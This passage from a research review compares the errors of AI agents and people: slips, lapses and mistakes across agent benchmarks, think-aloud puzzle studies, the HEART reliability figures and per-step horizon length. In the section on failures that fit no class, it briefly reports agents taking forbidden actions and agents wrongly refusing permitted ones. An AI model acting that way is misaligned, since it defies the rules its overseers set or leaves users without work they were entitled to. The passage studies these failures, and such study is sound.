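κ = (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

*P* is the share of annotator pairs that gave the same label, and *P*ₑ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa for the critical step was 0.91 on τ²-Bench and 0.67 on SWE-Bench Pro.

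These high figures show that annotators agreed on where a run went wrong. They agreed less on the phase of the error, which is the basis for the percentages above. Kappa for the phase was 0.73 on τ²-Bench and 0.42 on SWE-Bench Pro. On τ²-Bench, pairs of annotators chose the same phase 84 per cent of the time, but they would have agreed about 41 per cent of the time by chance because so many errors fell under reasoning. Kappa corrects for this chance agreement, so it is (0.84 − 0.41) / (1 − 0.41), or about 0.73. Kappa for what the error conflicted with was lower, at 0.41 on τ²-Bench and 0.38 on SWE-Bench Pro.

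The SWE-Bench Pro figures also leave out the hardest cases. The annotators worked on 110 runs, but Qi and colleagues kept only the 86 in which at least two of the three chose the same critical step. In those runs, pairs of annotators agreed on the step 66.7 per cent of the time. Including the other 24 runs, in which no pair agreed, lowers this to about 52 per cent.

The annotators were not fully independent either. They saw critical steps proposed by three language models, each of which had been given details of why the run had failed. The final labels matched a model's proposals in 31.4 to 76.8 per cent of runs, depending on the model, so no single model determined the result. Even so, seeing the same proposals may have made the annotators agree more often.

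People have similar trouble classifying human errors. Many accident investigators use the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which builds on Reason's work. Its developers reported that raters agreed well when classifying aviation accidents. But when Olsen and Shorrock tested a version of it at an Australian military air traffic control unit in 2010, raters agreed poorly, even on the broad categories.

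Erik Hollnagel, a Danish safety researcher, objected to such classes on more basic grounds. He distinguished the phenotype of an erroneous action (what an observer can see) from its genotype (the presumed cause). A recording can show that an action came too late, in the wrong order or on the wrong object, but not what the person intended. On this view, an investigator who writes "slip" has recorded a presumed cause as if it were an observation.

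The agreement figures from Qi and colleagues fit this criticism fairly well, since annotators agreed most on the location of the error and less on its nature. The fit is imperfect because even locating a critical error depends on judging what would have happened without it.

### Failures in accounting and IT operations

In *APEX-Accounting*, Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026) gave agents realistic bookkeeping tasks, such as reconciling accounts and posting transactions, and classified 74 low-scoring runs by the three best models, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Muse Spark 1.1. Accounting experts reviewed low-scoring runs, checked that the agents had erred and helped write the list of failure types. A language model then assigned one type to each of the 74 runs.

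Reasoning accounted for 79 per cent of Claude Fable 5's failures, 75 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol's and 59 per cent of Muse Spark 1.1's. None of the 74 failures came under tool use. Many of the reasoning failures look like mistakes. In one, Claude Fable 5 treated a programme director's report as a donor's written authorisation and released a restricted balance of $15,000. The two largest types were faulty logic about non-numerical information, with 22 cases, and unsuitable methods of filtering or combining data, with 16.

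But the reasoning class also includes seven cases of "forgetting the information", in which an agent worked out a correct intermediate result and then dropped or contradicted it without new evidence. These look more like lapses. If they are, lapses make up nearly a tenth of the 74 failures, although the top-level figures have no separate class for them.

The list also has a type for agents that analyze everything correctly but misstate the result in their answer. This type matches the definition of a slip almost exactly, and none of the 74 runs was assigned to it. That is stronger evidence that slips rarely ruin these tasks than the absence of tool errors is. However, Benchek and colleagues chose low-scoring runs. An agent that miscopied one figure might have lost only one of about 14 marks, so its run would probably not have been sampled.

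Results from IT operations suggest nearly the opposite. Sebin and colleagues applied MAST to 310 runs in which an agent diagnosed faults in computer systems. An action that did not match the agent's reasoning appeared in 92 per cent of Kimi-K2's failed runs and 94 per cent of GPT-OSS-120B's runs, but only 31 per cent of Gemini-3-Flash's. Kimi-K2 often identified the right next step and then ran an irrelevant or redundant command.

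The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Benchek and colleagues give each run a single label, while Sebin and colleagues record every type of failure in it. A long run with only one mismatched command still counts towards the 92 per cent. A redundant command may also not be a slip. Engineers often query the same measurement again to see whether a system has recovered, and more than 90 per cent of Kimi-K2's successful runs contained repeated steps.

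Sebin and colleagues do not state who or what assigned the labels, and they list the mismatch between reasoning and action as fatal in one place and recoverable in another. Their figures suggest that some models often act against their own reasoning, but are weak evidence that this causes the runs to fail.

### Errors of stronger and weaker models

As models get stronger, their remaining errors might be mostly errors of understanding rather than execution. Coca, Gaynor and colleagues (2025) tested this in *ASPERA* with 250 requests to a digital assistant, such as scheduling a recurring meeting around a manager's holidays. Each model had one attempt to write a program to carry out each request. The models are now old, and the strongest was o1.

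Among the stronger models, a larger share of the errors came from programs that ran but did the wrong thing. For example, when a user asked which of two colleagues would be on holiday for longer next month, the program added up all their holidays, not just those in the next month. Among the weaker models, a larger share of the programs crashed.

But a crash can result from a mistake rather than a slip. One program crashed because it tried to read an employee's team from a record that contained only the name. The code followed the model's plan, but the plan relied on a wrong assumption about the library, which makes the error a mistake. Coca and colleagues also repaired some of the crashing programs by hand. Only about 48 per cent of GPT-4o's and 25 per cent of GPT-3.5-turbo's could then complete the task. The rest contained another error, which the crash had hidden. Counting crashes as errors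 of execution therefore understates how often weaker models misunderstand.

A model can misunderstand fewer requests even when misunderstandings make up a larger share of its failures. GPT-3.5-turbo failed about 89 per cent of the tasks and o1 about 20 per cent. If misunderstandings caused more than about 22 per cent of GPT-3.5-turbo's failures, it misunderstood more requests than o1 did, even if every o1 failure was a misunderstanding. Stronger models may make fewer misunderstandings and fewer execution errors, with execution errors falling faster.

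The 2025 paper that introduced SWE-Bench Pro describes a similar difference. According to labels assigned by a language model, larger models more often submitted solutions that were wrong in substance, while smaller ones had more trouble with syntax, tools and managing their context.

In *Beyond Ideal Instruction*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) offer indirect evidence about newer models. They tested 19 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with simulated users who left out details, changed their minds or gave contradictory requirements. For each task, they wrote messages from a clear, cooperative user, then altered them. Nearly all the models did noticeably worse with the altered messages, and none succeeded in more than 40 per cent of cases overall.

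The tools and the underlying goal stayed the same, so most of the extra failures probably came from not working out what the user wanted. This suggests that errors of understanding remain common in strong models. It doesn't show a shift from one kind of error to another, because we can't tell from overall success rates what else went wrong. Strict marking also lowered the scores, because an agent had to make every essential call in the reference solution and could fail even if it reached the goal by another route.

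### Why counts of failed runs miss slips

Most of these counts start from failed runs, so they tend to miss errors that agents correct. Suppose an agent makes 40 slips and 10 mistakes over many runs. It corrects 38 of the slips and 2 of the mistakes, and each remaining error causes one run to fail. An annotator who marks only critical errors will find 8 mistakes and 2 slips. Mistakes will seem four times as common as slips, although the agent made four times as many slips as mistakes.

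These numbers are invented, but agents do correct many errors even in runs that fail. In a pilot study of 50 other failed runs, Qi and colleagues found that agents had repaired 205 of 331 non-critical errors. The example also assumes that agents repair slips more often than mistakes, but the pilot doesn't show whether they do.

In *Aegis*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) examined 142 failed runs from five benchmarks and labelled each at the first part of the task that the agent failed to complete. By definition, they exclude slips that the agent repaired without affecting the outcome, such as a command whose syntax it corrected. This suits their purpose of improving the tools and databases around the agent, but it means their results can't show how often such slips happen.

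Song and colleagues had a way to separate slips from mistakes. When an agent changes a flight reservation, they distinguish judging whether the airline's rules allow the change from making it, and an agent can get either part wrong. However, none of their six final types covers an agent that judges correctly and then makes the change badly. Two types concern finding information or keeping track of the current state, three concern using information and following rules or instructions, and one is for running out of turns or tokens.

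Labelling one error per run hides the others. In the run with the business-class upgrade, the automatic method found nine errors. The agent also left a $30 insurance fee out of its calculations, tried to pay with a certificate worth too little, and reused a payment method that had failed. The missing fee could well be a lapse, but the run counts only once in the distribution of critical errors. Benchek and colleagues describe a similar case in which the agent never opened a document that authorised certain costs. They classified the run as an incomplete search but also noted a later reasoning error.

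Language models do much of the labelling, and they are not very good at it. Qi and colleagues asked seven models to find the critical step in the record of a failed run. On SWE-Bench Pro, the models found the exact step in only 7.0 to 17.4 per cent of runs. The researchers' own method, which breaks the task into stages, reached 24.4 per cent. The best model that Deshpande and colleagues tested in 2025 got both the type and the location of errors right only 11 per cent of the time. Assigning a type to a whole run is easier than finding one step among more than a hundred, so labels for whole runs may be more reliable than these results suggest.

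Such judges may be especially likely to miss slips, since the models in the ToolComp study often could not identify a wrong tool input. Automatic labelling can also report slips that never happened, as the text search in the poker experiments did.

In these collections, therefore, slips seldom seem to be the main error in a failed run, at least for the stronger models. This doesn't establish that agents rarely slip, because measuring how often they do would require labelling every step in successful runs as well as failed ones.

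### Failures that fit no class

Some failures are neither slips nor mistakes because their cause lies mainly outside the agent. When Zhu and colleagues ran several benchmarks in their own harness, GPT-3.5-Turbo's score on a set of database tasks rose from the original 36.7 per cent to 63.3 per cent. They attribute much of this to their structured format for tool calls, which caused fewer parsing failures than the original text format. Someone labelling the original runs might have blamed the model for many slips that a different interface would have prevented.

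The harness can also cause what looks like a bad decision by the model. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to trace a football coach's old school and name its current headmistress. In the benchmark's original harness, it stopped after 3 of its 20 steps and answered "I do not know", the reply that the harness's instructions supplied for such cases. In Zhu and colleagues' harness, the same model found the right name with the same search tools. This is a single chosen example, and the two harnesses differed in several ways. But an annotator who saw only the first run would probably have recorded that the model gave up too soon.

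Web pages cause similar problems. When Zhu and colleagues replaced live web access with saved pages, Qwen3-30B-A3B's score on search tasks rose from 24.5 to 59.0 per cent. They warn that the saved pages also changed what content the model could read and how that content was presented, so blocked or altered pages explain only part of the gap. An agent that can't open a page because the site blocks it has neither slipped nor made a mistake. Qi and colleagues put such cases in a separate category, in which the agent acts reasonably but the environment responds abnormally.

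Running out of steps is harder to classify because it describes how a run ended, not why. The agent may have repeated the same slip, followed a hopeless plan or needed only a few more steps. This category accounted for 32.4 per cent of GPT-5-mini's labels in the study by Zhu and colleagues.

The task itself can be at fault. An agent can be marked as failing because the answer key is wrong, so Benchek and colleagues spent much of their analysis checking that failures were real, and they corrected the marking problems they found. The request can also be unclear. If an agent guesses wrong about what the user meant, this is a mistake only if it had a better option, such as asking. The accounting list includes failing to ask for clarification, but Benchek and colleagues left out tasks that required a person's involvement, so the agents had little opportunity to show whether they would ask.

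Broken rules are also hard to classify, because the agent taxonomies mostly do not record whether the agent knew the rule and broke it deliberately. Qi and colleagues put forbidden actions in their "action" category, along with malformed tool calls. Song and colleagues' "domain rule violation" type covers both agents that do something forbidden and agents that wrongly refuse to do something allowed. The agents that wrongly refuse have misunderstood a rule without breaking it.

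## Human and agent errors on the same tasks

Collections of failed agent runs do not show that agents err differently from people, because people might fail at the same jobs in the same way. For example, a human bookkeeper who took the programme director's report for the donor's authorisation would also have made a mistake rather than a slip. A fair comparison requires people and agents to attempt the same tasks, with errors defined the same way for both.

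### Errors in unfamiliar games

*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier et al., 2026) comes closest to this. It uses ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games without instructions. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and has to find out what the controls do, how the objects behave and how to win. In one game, the player has to move and rotate shapes until their connectors meet. Later levels add new rules or combine old ones.

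Liu and colleagues paid people to play up to three games each while thinking aloud into a microphone. An on-screen message reminded them to keep talking after about ten seconds of silence. The analysis covers 136,876 actions from 144 completed games by 64 people. For comparison, the researchers took 119 completed games from public records of agents running on Claude or GPT models. Each agent used one of three harnesses (VISTA, Schema or OPINE-World), which help a model remember what it has seen or build and test an account of the game.

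The study sorts errors into three types. A false belief is a wrong conclusion about how the game works that the player has accepted, not just tentatively guessed. For example, one player thought a shape had to enter another shape before its length could change, then found that clicking its white end was enough. A failed plan is an attempt that does not reach a goal the player set. An execution deviation is an input that differs from the one the player intended, such as a click that lands just outside a button.

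| Type of error | Human errors | Corrected | Share of human errors (%) | Model errors | Corrected | Share of model errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | 15 | 11 | 1.3 | 593 | 451 | 41.7 |
| Failed plan | 1,002 | 916 | 86.9 | 822 | 728 | 57.8 |
| Execution deviation | 136 | 134 | 11.8 | 7 | 6 | 0.5 |

An execution deviation is a slip as defined here, while false beliefs and most failed plans are mistakes. The scheme has no class for lapses. Some failed plans are not errors, because in a game without instructions, trying something that doesn't work may be the best way to learn. In both groups, more than a quarter of the actions served both to pursue a goal and to gather information.

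Most human errors in the table were misjudgements rather than slips, since 88 per cent were false beliefs or failed plans. People had about as many failed plans per completed game as agents, 7.0 against 6.9. But agents had about five false beliefs per game, compared with one in every ten games for people. People made nearly one execution deviation per game, compared with one in every 17 games for agents.

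People slipped about once per 1,000 actions. The study gives no action count for the 119 agent games, so the agents' rate is uncertain, but it was almost certainly lower. To match the human rate, the agents would have had to finish their games in about 59 actions on average. That would be very few for a game with at least six levels, and people took about 950.

### Does the comparison favour the agents?

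People pressed arrow keys or on-screen buttons and clicked with a mouse, so they could miss a target by a few pixels. Agents sent commands instead, and clicked by giving the coordinates of a cell. The ARC Prize Foundation, which designed the games, explains in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that it kept the controls simple so that the difficulty would lie in the logic. There are at most five action keys, an undo key and a click.

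Agents that act through commands can still make slips, as the wrong clicks in the ROSE experiments suggest. But the harness may take over much of the work in which a slip could occur. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness in which the model writes a program that predicts the effect of each action. Software can then use that program to search for a sequence of actions that reaches a target. The harness sends the actions to the game one at a time and stops as soon as a result differs from the prediction. A person with the same help would think about how the game works and let a machine find the route and press the keys.

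An agent in this harness can still slip while writing the program. For example, it may understand that an enemy turns round at row 40 but type 46. The program then contains a false statement about the game, so an annotator would probably record a false belief or a failed plan. Some of the agents' slips may therefore be counted in the other two rows of the table.

The gap in false beliefs is probably smaller than it looks, because agents write down far more of what they believe. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that the models' code and notes contain explicit claims that an annotator can check, while people do not say everything they think. People were also vaguer, and a vague claim can be wrong in far fewer ways than a precise one. Half of the human games contained a description of a rule that left out details, compared with 14.3 per cent of the agent games. For example, one player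 said that an enemy followed the player's path, without saying how far behind. An agent in the same game listed the five rows that an enemy patrolled and worked out that a round trip took eight moves.

Some human errors classed as failed plans probably also involve false beliefs. One player decided to put an orange object in place before moving a yellow one, then discovered that moving the yellow one also shifted the orange one. The player must have assumed that the two moved independently. Liu and colleagues give this as an example of a failed plan. If an agent had written the same assumption in its notes, its error might also have been labelled a false belief.

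However, differences in how much people and agents say cannot explain the gap in slips. If we exclude false beliefs, execution deviations still make up 12.0 per cent of the remaining human errors and 0.8 per cent of the remaining agent errors.

Comparing only completed games affects the human results more than the agent results. It excludes people who gave up or ran out of time, who were more likely to have been stuck on a misunderstanding than on a stray click. Including them would probably lower the share of slips among human errors. Only six of the 75 Schema and OPINE-World agent runs failed, so excluding those changes little, but the VISTA runs were all chosen because they succeeded. Using only completed games also makes both groups look better at correcting errors, because a player who makes a serious error usually has to correct it to finish.

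The counts look exact, but some of the labels behind them may be wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model that also played many of the agent games, did much of the annotation. Liu and colleagues checked samples of its other labels and found nearly all correct, including 97 of 100 labels for when a player had recognised a rule, but they report no such check for the error labels. Slips are also easier to notice in people, who may say aloud that they pressed the wrong key. Even so, annotators would have had to miss about 180 slips by agents for both groups to have the same share of slips, so missed slips alone are unlikely to explain the difference.

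The result therefore supports only the claim that, in these games, agents with strong harnesses very rarely sent an input they did not intend. It does not show whether models slip less than people when they have to produce every detail themselves.

### Small errors in drawn answers

*ARCANA* (Chen, Wang and Wang, 2026) tested this more directly, although its main subject was analogies. It used 200 puzzles that require the solver to infer a rule from pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. Many of the rules imitate something familiar, such as ice melting in hot water. Eighty students drew their answers with a grid editor, and four models wrote theirs as tables of numbers, without software to produce the tables for them.

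Chen and colleagues labelled an answer a "typo" if it showed the right rule but had one or two wrong cells or blocks. Some of the human typos were slips, such as accidentally colouring a piece of the floor as water. Others look like lapses, as when a student drew an object in the water where it had fallen but did not erase it from its starting place.

Typos made up 10.6 per cent of all human answers and 15 per cent of those that showed the right rule. Among model answers that showed the right rule, the share was 10 per cent for GPT 5.2, 23 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5, 32 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast and 35 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Three of the four models therefore had a higher share than people did.

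These percentages are rough. One author judged every answer, and the models seldom found the right rule, so the figure for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from only a few dozen answers. The definition of a typo was also broad. It included an answer in which Gemini had moved the whole upper part of a tower of cups one column to the right. Chen and colleagues point out that people would be unlikely to make this error because it is so easy to see. Their example of a comparable human typo is a fish with one cell missing from its tail.

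Gemini's error may be a slip in the sense that the rule was right and the output was wrong, but it probably happened differently from a human slip. A person moves a shape as a whole and may lose a cell at the edge, while a model writes the grid row by row, so one extra zero in each row can shift everything after it. The models are about a year old and newer ones may do better, but the results make it unlikely that models are generally immune to slips.

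### Rebuilding the rules behind wrong answers

People and agents had similar numbers of failed plans in the think-aloud study, but this doesn't show that their plans were wrong in similar ways. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, looked for the rules behind wrong answers. They used puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, an older benchmark in the same series. These puzzles have the same form as Chen's but rely on shapes, colours and positions rather than analogies. The study used answers from a dataset of more than 1,700 people and from two open-weight models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-OSS-120B answered at three levels of reasoning effort, which control how much it writes before answering.

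The method starts with a short program that solves the puzzle correctly. Given a wrong answer, a language model suggests changes to a few lines of the program that might produce that answer. Software then runs the altered program and keeps it only if its output matches the wrong answer, allowing up to two mismatched cells on all but the smallest grids. The researchers made 15 attempts for each wrong answer.

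One puzzle shows several shapes, and the solver has to colour the odd one out red and the rest blue. The most common wrong answer matched a program that coloured the rightmost shape red. This rule fits the first two examples but not the third.

The method found a program for 49.1 per cent of the humans' wrong answers and 51.5 to 62.8 per cent of the models'. The other answers may follow no rule, or a rule too different from the correct one for the method to find. The method could replace lines but not add them, so it would also tend to miss answers from people who made a puzzle more complicated than it was.

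This limitation matters because a main finding is that both people and models oversimplify. The method can only shorten a program or leave its length unchanged, so it would make any answer look simple. LeGris and colleagues therefore applied it to correct answers as a control. On the puzzles with hand-written solutions, the programs for people's wrong answers were 19.1 per cent shorter than the originals, compared with 5.2 per cent for the control programs. The models' errors were also simpler than the control, most of all for GPT-OSS-120B at low effort.

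Both groups also adopted rules that fitted only some of the examples. Of the errors that the method could model on these puzzles, such rules accounted for 22 per cent of the humans' and 15 to 34 per cent of the AI models'. The most common error in both groups was to apply the right operation to the wrong feature, as in the puzzle with the rightmost shape.

LeGris and colleagues compare this to satisficing, accepting the first option that seems good enough. It also resembles the trust in a first hypothesis that Reason describes in knowledge-based mistakes. But the programs only show which rule would give the answer, not how anyone arrived at it. People's partial rules fitted the first examples more often than the last, as if people had stopped checking early. But the puzzle designers may have put the easier examples first, and the models showed the pattern less consistently.

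### The slips that the study removed

The study cannot show whether people slip more than models, because LeGris and colleagues first removed the answers most likely to be slips. They wanted to study errors of reasoning, so they discarded any answer with only one or two wrong cells on a grid of ten or more, since they thought many of these were probably misclicks. They also discarded blank grids and copies of the puzzle. They then treated each remaining answer as the correct application of some rule, so any slip left in the data would look like a mistake.

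Near-misses made up 4.4 per cent of people's wrong answers on the puzzles that the models also attempted. They made up 10.6 per cent of wrong answers for Qwen3.5-27B, and 7.3, 4.2 and 2.0 per cent for GPT-OSS-120B at high, medium and low effort. The share is larger for better models because they make fewer other errors, not because they slip more. Near-misses were between 1.3 and 2.0 per cent of all responses in all four model settings. People solved about 60 per cent of these puzzles on a single attempt, so near-misses were roughly 2 per cent of their answers too.

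On this measure, people and models were about equally likely to spoil a nearly perfect answer. This is weak evidence about slips, because some near-misses must come from slightly wrong rules, but it fits Chen's results better than it fits the large gap in ARC-AGI-3.

The filtered answers may also still contain lapses. Programs that skipped a single drawing or recolouring step accounted for about 12 per cent of the human errors and 2 to 9 per cent of the models'. But a missing step alone doesn't show that the person forgot it.

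### Are AI mistakes different in kind?

Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, argue that AI errors differ from human ones in their weirdness, rather than in their frequency or severity. Human mistakes usually come at the edge of a person's knowledge. They also cluster, so someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong, and will often admit to not knowing. In Schneier and Sanders's view, language models' errors are spread almost at random across topics, so a model might fail at calculus or suggest that cabbages eat goats, and it expresses as much confidence when it is wrong as when it is right.

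If Schneier and Sanders are right, safeguards that rely on the usual pattern of human error may not work for AI. Casinos rotate their dealers because people make mistakes after doing the same task for too long, but a model does not get tired. But they note that the wording of a question affects both people and models, and that both may lose track of the middle of a long document.

In the puzzle results, people and models oversimplified in similar ways, which counts against the idea that the models' errors are themselves weird. LeGris and colleagues trained classifiers to tell human errors from model errors using the rebuilt programs, with limited success. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifiers scored 0.68 to 0.77 for GPT-OSS-120B at low and medium effort, but only 0.57 to 0.63 for the two stronger configurations. About 10 per cent of the stronger configurations'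 errors fitted no recognisable category, compared with 22 per cent of people's. However, the classifiers used only simple counts of the operations in each program, and any truly bizarre answers are likely to be in the half that the method could not model.

The evidence gives Schneier and Sanders more support on where errors occur. People and models found different puzzles hard. Their success rates correlated at only 0.30 to 0.34, so a person would be a poor judge of which puzzles a model would fail. The models' success rates correlated with one another at 0.49 to 0.82, which suggests that their errors are not random and that models have weak spots of their own. However, three of the four sets of model answers came from the same model at different levels of effort.

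The evidence on confidence is mixed. Agents in the ARC-AGI-3 games sometimes admitted ignorance. In 119 games, there were 29 occasions when an agent stated that it did not understand a rule and could offer no explanation, and 83 when it had not worked out the goal. The corresponding human figures, from 144 games, were 79 and 57. However, the agents had accepted all 593 false beliefs as conclusions, and there is no sign that they corrected 142 of them. This is consistent with confident error, but the study did not measure the agents' confidence, and people may have held many false beliefs that they never mentioned.

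The right safeguard depends on the task as well as on who is doing it. A guard against unintended inputs could have prevented at most seven of the agents' 1,422 recorded errors in ARC-AGI-3. In Chen's puzzles, a reliable check of each finished grid would have fixed between a tenth and a third of the models' answers that had the right rule.

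## How reliably people and agents carry out routine steps

Engineers who calculate how often a valve will fail also want to know how often its operator will make an error. Specialists in human reliability have supplied such figures since the 1980s, and they show that people rarely make errors in routine work but often do on new problems. Researchers have begun to measure language models similarly, by counting how many simple steps a model can carry out before it makes an error.

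### Human error rates by type of task

The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), which Jerry Williams introduced in 1985, is a widely used source of figures on human error. It sorts tasks into nine types and gives each a nominal probability of error. The table shows six of the types, with the probabilities and ranges given in *Human reliability analysis in de-energization of power line using HEART* (Aghaei, Mirzaei Aliabadi and colleagues, 2021).

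| Type of task | Probability of error | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Totally unfamiliar, done at speed with no real idea of the consequences | 0.55 | 0.35–0.97 |
| Restoring or changing a system in one attempt, without supervision or procedures | 0.26 | 0.14–0.42 |
| Complex, requiring a high level of understanding and skill | 0.16 | 0.12–0.28 |
| Routine, highly practised and quick | 0.02 | up to 0.045 |
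| Restoring or changing a system by following procedures, with some checking | 0.003 | 0.0008–0.007 |
| Completely familiar, done several times an hour by motivated and highly trained people | 0.0004 | 0.00008–0.009 |

The probabilities in the first and last rows differ by a factor of almost 1,400, but familiarity isn't the only difference between the tasks. The unfamiliar task is also rushed, while the familiar one leaves time to correct errors. The two rows about restoring or changing a system make a fairer comparison because people do much the same job in both. They err about 87 times less often when they have procedures and some checking. This pair comes close to the difference between reasoning a problem out and applying a stored rule, although HEART doesn't use Rasmussen's levels.

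An analyst then adjusts the nominal probability for conditions that make errors more likely:

*P* = *P*₀ × Π [(*m* − 1) × *a* + 1]

*P*₀ is the nominal error probability, and the product runs over all the conditions that apply. For each condition, *m* is the most it can multiply the error probability by, and *a* is how strongly it applies, from 0 to 1. Unfamiliarity has the largest multiplier, 17, followed by shortage of time, at 11. For an electrician, checking that a power line is dead is a routine task with a nominal error probability of 0.02. If the situation is half as unfamiliar as it could be, the adjustment is (17 − 1) × 0.5 + 1 = 9, and the probability rises to 0.18.

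The Human Cognitive Reliability method, from 1984, uses Rasmussen's levels directly. It has separate curves for skill-based, rule-based and knowledge-based behaviour. Each gives the probability that nuclear operators have still not responded after a time *t*, when their median response time is *T*. In the standard worked example of skill-based behaviour, the curve is:

*P*(*t*) = exp(−[(*t*/*T* − 0.7) / 0.407]^1.2)

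In this example, a crew has 79 seconds to shut down a reactor by hand, and its median time, adjusted for stress, is 32 seconds. The formula gives a probability of about 0.003 that the crew does not act in time. If the crew had only 40 seconds, the probability would be about 0.24. The method covers slow and missing responses but not wrong ones, so its results are not directly comparable with HEART's.

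People still make most of their errors in routine work, because they do so much more of it. *Human Error Types*, an online summary, puts 61 per cent of errors at the skill-based level, 27 per cent at the rule-based level and 11 per cent at the knowledge-based level. Suppose a technician carries out 20,000 completely familiar actions and meets four totally unfamiliar situations. At HEART's rates, the technician will make about eight errors in the familiar actions and two in the unfamiliar situations, so routine work accounts for nearly four-fifths of the errors.

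The share of each type of error depends on the mix of work, which is probably why slips were a small minority of the human errors in the unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games.

### How far the figures rest on judgement

HEART relies on the analyst to choose the type of task and estimate how strongly each condition applies. If a second expert rated the unfamiliarity of the electrician's situation at only a tenth of the maximum, the estimated probability of error would be 0.052 instead of 0.18. Aghaei and colleagues propose weighting such estimates by how reliable each expert's judgement is. In the Human Cognitive Reliability method, assigning a task to the wrong level can change the result by a factor of up to 100.

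HEART's built-in numbers also involve judgement. Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, searched some 25,000 papers for evidence on HEART's 38 conditions and found 180 that met their standard. They set each multiplier by looking at how the data clustered and estimating the worst case. They left 32 of the conditions unchanged, some only because they found nothing to challenge the original value. Williams was also assessing his own method. A later review of the task types found 175 usable sources and mostly confirmed the original probabilities, but it reported important gaps at the low and high ends, on which the contrast between routine and unfamiliar work depends.

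Some error figures for air traffic control have a firmer basis. In *Application of the CARA HRA Tool to Air Traffic Management Safety Cases*, Gibson and Kirwan describe a version of HEART for controllers that draws on published experiments and simulations where possible. It gives a probability of 0.002 for both a verbal slip in an instruction and a physical slip between two simple choices. The probability of error in solving a complex conflict between aircraft under time pressure is 0.19, or 95 times as high. The values for managing routine traffic and spotting routine conflicts, which are closer to rule-based work, are placeholders until better data are available.

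These error rates depend on the design of the display as well as on familiarity. Controllers fail to respond properly to a visual change on the display with a probability of 0.13, but this falls to 0.0004 for a unique and trusted alarm that they can both see and hear. Both responses are simple, so the design of the display can make as much difference as the level of performance.

Some evidence suggests that the methods work. According to *Estimating the impact of label design*, Kirwan and colleagues compared estimates from HEART and two other techniques with known values and found a significant overall correlation. The US nuclear regulator (NRC) still used a structured panel to estimate error probabilities for one of its newer methods, though another NRC project has collected data from the literature to reduce reliance on such panels.

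Good evidence supports the direction of the human pattern, but its size is uncertain. HEART gives a range of about one error in 100 attempts to one in 12,500 for a completely familiar task. The controllers' slip rate of one in 500 falls within that range, as does the rate of about one slip per 1,000 actions in the ARC-AGI-3 games.

### Giving a model the plan and the knowledge

If agents shared the human pattern, they should be highly reliable at a simple task they already know how to do. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested this by giving language models both the plan and the knowledge they needed. The prompt contained a dictionary that paired common five-letter English words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. For example, if "apple" were 12 and "chair" were −5,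 the total would go from 0 to 12 and then to 7.

In the first experiment, the models had to answer without writing any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made an error by the fifteenth turn in more than half its runs. The models were much more accurate when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add them, so the difficulty came from combining the two. Malformed answers were not the main cause of the errors.

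Sinha and colleagues did not test people on the task, and someone who kept the total in their head would make errors too. Adding two-digit numbers is also not a practised action the way changing gear is. It is closer to following a written procedure, for which HEART gives an error probability of 0.003.

### How reliability per step limits the length of a task

A small error rate can have a large effect on a long task. If a model carries out each step correctly with probability *p*, it completes *H* steps without error with probability *p* multiplied by itself *H* times. To find how many steps it can manage with a success rate of *s*, set the two equal and take logarithms:

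*p*^*H* = *s*

*H* × ln(*p*) = ln(*s*)

*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

Sinha and colleagues call *H* the horizon length. The table gives its value for an even chance of success, *s* = 0.5.

| Success per step | Error rate | Horizon length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 in 100 | 69 steps |
| 0.999 | 1 in 1,000 | 693 steps |
| 0.9999 | 1 in 10,000 | 6,931 steps |

Each tenfold cut in the error rate makes the horizon about ten times longer. Improving from 99 to 99.9 per cent would hardly show on an ordinary test, but it turns a model that probably fails within 70 steps into one that can manage nearly 700. A horizon of 15 turns corresponds to a success rate of about 95.5 per cent per turn, or one error in 22. Qwen3-32B therefore averaged no better than that, despite its near-perfect first turn.

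The formula assumes that every step has the same chance of success, that an error at one step doesn't affect the others, and that the model never corrects an error. Agents often do correct their own errors, which makes them more reliable than the formula predicts, but failures of the other two assumptions can make them less reliable.

### Errors that make further errors more likely

In the running-sum task, accuracy fell as a run went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to whatever total it had reached, so one wrong total didn't make every later turn count as wrong. The decline could still have come from the growing length of the prompt or from the earlier errors in it.

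Sinha and colleagues separated the effect of length from the effect of earlier errors by rewriting the model's previous answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measuring accuracy at turn 100. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, the models they tested first were less accurate than at the start, so length played a part. Adding errors to the history lowered accuracy further, an effect they call self-conditioning.

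Larger models (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters) were still nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but they became less accurate as the share of errors in the history rose. A plausible explanation is that models learn in training to continue a text in the most likely way, and a list full of wrong totals is likely to continue with another wrong one.

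Sinha and colleagues point out that people usually get better at a task as they repeat it, and HEART's 38 conditions do not include having just made an error. The human scheme would therefore not lead an investigator to look for self-conditioning as a cause of error. Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning on more realistic agent benchmarks, so it isn't limited to sums.

Removing the earlier turns from the prompt reduced the effect, while asking the model to check its answers did not fully solve the problem. A harness that clears away failed attempts might therefore make later steps more reliable. But it would also remove the evidence of what had failed, so an agent might try it again.

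### Reasoning before each answer

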